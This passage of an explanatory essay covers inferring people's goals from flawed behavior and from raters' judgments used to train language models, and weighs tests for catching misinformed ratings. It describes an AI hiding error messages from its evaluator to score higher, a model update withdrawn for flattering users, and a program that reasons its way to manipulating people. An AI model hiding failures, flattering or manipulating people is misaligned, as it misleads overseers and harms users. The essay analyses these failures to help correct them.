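The researchers tested this on simulated people moving around a grid in search of rewards. Some were shortsighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were too confident or too cautious about slipping off course. Each kind also had a version that made random mistakes. After inferring the rewards, the program planned its own route, and they measured what share of the maximum true reward it collected.

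| What the program assumed | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| People always take the best action | 67.0% |
| People take better actions more often | 79.7% |
| It knows their goals in some tasks, and learns how they plan | 89.5% |
| They are close to rational, and it learns how they plan | 85.0% to 86.4% |
| It learns how they plan, with neither further assumption | −3.9% to 2.6% |

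The ranges come from two ways of training the network. The bottom row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's result in practice. Without some assumption about rationality or goals, the program learned almost nothing useful, even from 8,000 demonstrations.

The program did better when it learned the simulated person's errors than when it assumed the wrong ones, but the neural network modeled her planning imprecisely. When she was perfectly rational and the program used an exact model of her planning, it collected 98.1 percent of the maximum. With the learned planners it collected about 87 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for now, this loss was larger than the benefit of learning people's biases.

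Their test was also easier than the headache shopper's case. With an exact planner that assumed rationality, the program collected over 96 percent of the maximum from most of the biased people, as long as they made no random mistakes. Shah and colleagues suggest that similar results occurred elsewhere in the experiment because a biased person who eventually reaches the best square still reveals where it is. The shopper's error, however, leads her to the wrong pill.

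Later work has improved the methods but still needs known goals or other outside help. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a program on examples of behavior paired with the correct rewards, so that it learns to infer rewards from behavior without an explicit model of how people plan. The program did nearly as well as possible on an earlier test with imperfect behavior. But the people it serves must behave like those in its examples, and somebody must know what the people in the examples wanted. A researcher can assign the goal when a robot is moving objects around a table, but to train the pill-buying program she would need shoppers whose liking for the brand she had already measured.

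*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who start out choosing badly and improve with experience. It proves that a program can infer such a person's preferences in some settings and that no method can guarantee this in others. The approach suits errors that experience corrects, but a shopper who is happy with the brand and rarely tries the generic may keep her false belief for years.

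A program can also ask for help with particular features of a task. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) learns from a person's demonstrations, then asks her to demonstrate again while attending to a feature she seems to have neglected. It treats her new demonstrations as reliable evidence about that feature and her original ones as evidence about whatever she was attending to then. The method relies on both sets reflecting the same preferences. It resembles an economist's comparison of people's choices before and after they receive information, and it has the same weakness. If the robot's request makes her overestimate the feature's importance, her new demonstrations will exaggerate how much she cares about it.

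### How much a wrong model of the person matters

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it would help to know whether small errors in the model lead to small errors in the inferred goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give a precise version of this question. Let g be the way a person really turns her reward function R* into behavior, and f the way the program thinks she does. The program then settles on a reward function R such that

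f(R) = g(R*)

In the shopper's case, g includes her false belief and R* includes no taste for the brand. Since f assumes accurate beliefs, the only R that matches her purchases includes a taste worth $3. Skalse and Abate call f robust to g, within a margin ε, if every R the program might infer is within ε of R*. They also require, among other technical conditions, that the program come within ε when its model is right. Two reward functions count as close if they rank behaviors in a similar order, even if the numbers in one are a hundred times larger.

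They conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, suppose a woman chooses between two equally priced pills and takes pill A 51 percent of the time. With α at 1, A is worth about 4 cents more to her than B. If the store's layout lowers her rate to 49 percent, and the program's model doesn't account for layout, the program will infer that B is worth about 4 cents more, reversing her ranking.

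However, the reversal costs her only 4 cents a purchase. Skalse and Abate's measure leaves out the size of the stakes because it rescales every reward function before comparing them. Rescaling is reasonable if the program might use what it learns where much more is at stake, but it makes the result look worse than it is for a program that only buys pills.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a longer treatment, reviews experiments on the same question. One found that wrong models of human behavior can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that better models reduce those errors. Another found that being wrong about which options a person was choosing from can be catastrophic. A program would make this mistake about the man in the cafeteria if it assumed he had noticed the soup.

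*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches more optimistic conclusions. If a person is slightly mistaken about her goal, the reward a program learns from her will work about as well in new settings as her own choices would have. Within limits, a program that misjudges how random her choices are will only multiply the inferred rewards by a constant.

This result assumes that she acts on the same slightly wrong goal everywhere, but a false belief about one product may not affect her other choices. Suppose the shopper also buys allergy pills, at the same prices and with the same benefits, and knows that the generic works as well as the brand. She will choose the generic 88 percent of the time. A program that has concluded that she values brands in general at $3 will always buy the branded allergy pill, and do worse than she would. A program that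 looked at her allergy purchases before acting would have some evidence that her headache purchases reflect a belief about the headache pill, because someone who liked familiar boxes would probably like them for both products.

### When people rate a language model's answers

Companies that train language models rely heavily on ratings, in which a rater sees two answers to the same request and says which is better. The company then fits a reward model, a program that scores answers, usually by assuming that raters' judgments follow the logistic formula with these scores as the values. It then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly.

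A rater's false beliefs affect the scores just as a shopper's affect her purchases. Suppose the first headache shopper rates two answers to someone who asks which pill to buy, one recommending the generic and the other the brand. If she judges each by the result she expects, with α at 1, she will prefer the brand answer 73 percent of the time. The reward model will give that answer the higher score, and the language model will learn to recommend the brand to everyone who asks, spreading an error that used to cost one person $2.

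Raters may also see only part of what a system did. In an example in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), an AI system installs software and can hide error messages. The rater sees only the installation log and has to guess whether an empty log means that nothing went wrong or that the system hid an error.

An example with invented numbers shows why a system can score higher by hiding errors. Suppose the installation works 60 percent of the time and prints an error message only when it fails. The evaluator gives no points when she sees an error message and 10 × (1 − h) points when the log is empty, where h is her estimate of the chance that an error was hidden. If h is 0.1, an empty log gets 9 points. A system that hides nothing has an empty log 60 percent of the time, so it averages 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 points. A system that hides its errors always has an empty log, so it gets 9 points every time,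 even though the installation works no more often. If the evaluator becomes more suspicious, both scores fall in the same proportion, so hiding errors raises the score unless she is certain that every empty log hides one.

Like the shopper whose pharmacist misinformed her, the evaluator may have reasoned well from the information she had. Bernheim's strict test would then keep her rating, while Harsanyi's correction for facts would change it. Harsanyi's approach is clearly more useful here because the company wants software that works, whether or not the evaluator was to blame for missing a failure.

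Users' ratings are also a problem, because people like being agreed with. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing what they said. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

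A thumbs-up for flattery is as ambiguous as a purchase of the brand. One user may believe the model when it calls his business plan brilliant, and invest his savings. Another may know the praise is exaggerated and enjoy it anyway. Harsanyi would correct the first user's preference and respect the second's. Both users give the same rating, so a company that wants to treat them differently needs other evidence.

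A system that learns from people's reactions can also change what they do and then learn from the result. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a program that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. They show that even a program that tries to give people what they want might have a reason to manipulate them. Suppose it can earn 10 points by serving someone's real goal. It could instead push him into pursuing another goal that is very easy to satisfy, worth 1,000 points if it is what he really wants, which the program thinks has a 1 percent chance of being true. If it isn't what he wants, he still gets 6 points by his real goal. The average is then

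0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 6 = 15.94

so the program does better, by its own calculation, to manipulate him, even though it is 99 percent sure that this will make him worse off.

### Which of the economists' tests a company could use

Unlike an economist working from old receipts, a company that collects ratings can still talk to the people who made the choices, so several of the economists' tests would work on raters.

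| Test | How a company could apply it to ratings | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about beliefs | Ask raters how likely they think it is that each answer is correct | A little more of each rater's time | The question may change the rating |
| Inform and compare | Have raters rate again after learning the facts | Someone has to establish the facts | Raters may defer to whoever informs them |
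| Compare with experts | Have doctors rate medical answers, and programmers rate code | Expert pay | Experts may have different tastes |
| Use a dominated option | Pair an answer with a copy that contains an added error | Very little | It finds careless raters but doesn't correct their other ratings |
| Describe the same thing twice | Show the same content in a confident and a cautious tone | One extra rating | It doesn't show which rating is right |

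In a made-up example, a rater earns $30 an hour and takes two minutes over each comparison, so each comparison costs $1. Asking her what she believes might take another 30 seconds, which would cost 25 cents. Over 100,000 comparisons, asking every time would add $25,000, while asking one time in twenty would add $1,250. Asking only some of the time also lets the company check whether the question changes the ratings.

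Informing raters costs far more. If an expert who earns $90 an hour needs 20 minutes to establish the facts behind a comparison, that is $30, plus $1 for the second rating. Doing this for all 100,000 comparisons would cost $3.1 million, but a random sample of 1,000 would cost $31,000. If informed raters in the sample changed their minds about 2 percent of poems and 30 percent of medical answers, the company would know to spend its money for experts on medical answers. Some raters should also rate twice without learning anything new, since people don't always give the same answer the second time.

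The cost is much lower when the missing facts are already on the company's computers. The evaluator of the software installation doesn't need an expert to tell her whether the system hid an error. The company can record every error message where the system can't hide it and add those messages to the log she reads. It then pays only for her extra reading time, which could be considerable if the log is long.

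Once the company has found a misinformed rating, it could delete it, as Bernheim and Rangel would. But on a subject that most raters misunderstand, this would leave few ratings, and those would come from unusually well-informed people who may want different things from an answer than other raters do. The company could instead follow Harsanyi and recalculate the rating with the true probabilities in place of the rater's. This works for the shopper, because we know what relief and money are worth to her. It is much harder for a rater weighing accuracy against tone and length, because the company would have to know how much each of these matters to her.

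The company can't use any of these tests to determine whether a user who enjoys flattery ought to enjoy it. If he knows the praise is exaggerated and still wants it, asking or informing him would not reveal an error. The company may have good reasons to refuse to flatter him, but it can't claim to be correcting his beliefs.

For the shopper herself, the program could say that the two pills work equally well and ask which she wants. This takes a few seconds and works whether or not she likes the box. But if the program learns from her immediate approval, it may learn that she rates it higher when it agrees with her about the brand. The company could instead ask for her rating after she has used the generic for a while. She would learn little from one success, because she already expects the pill to work 60 percent of the time. But five successes in a row are about 7.6 times as likely if it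 works 90 percent of the time as if it works 60 percent of the time, so they would give her good reason to change her mind.
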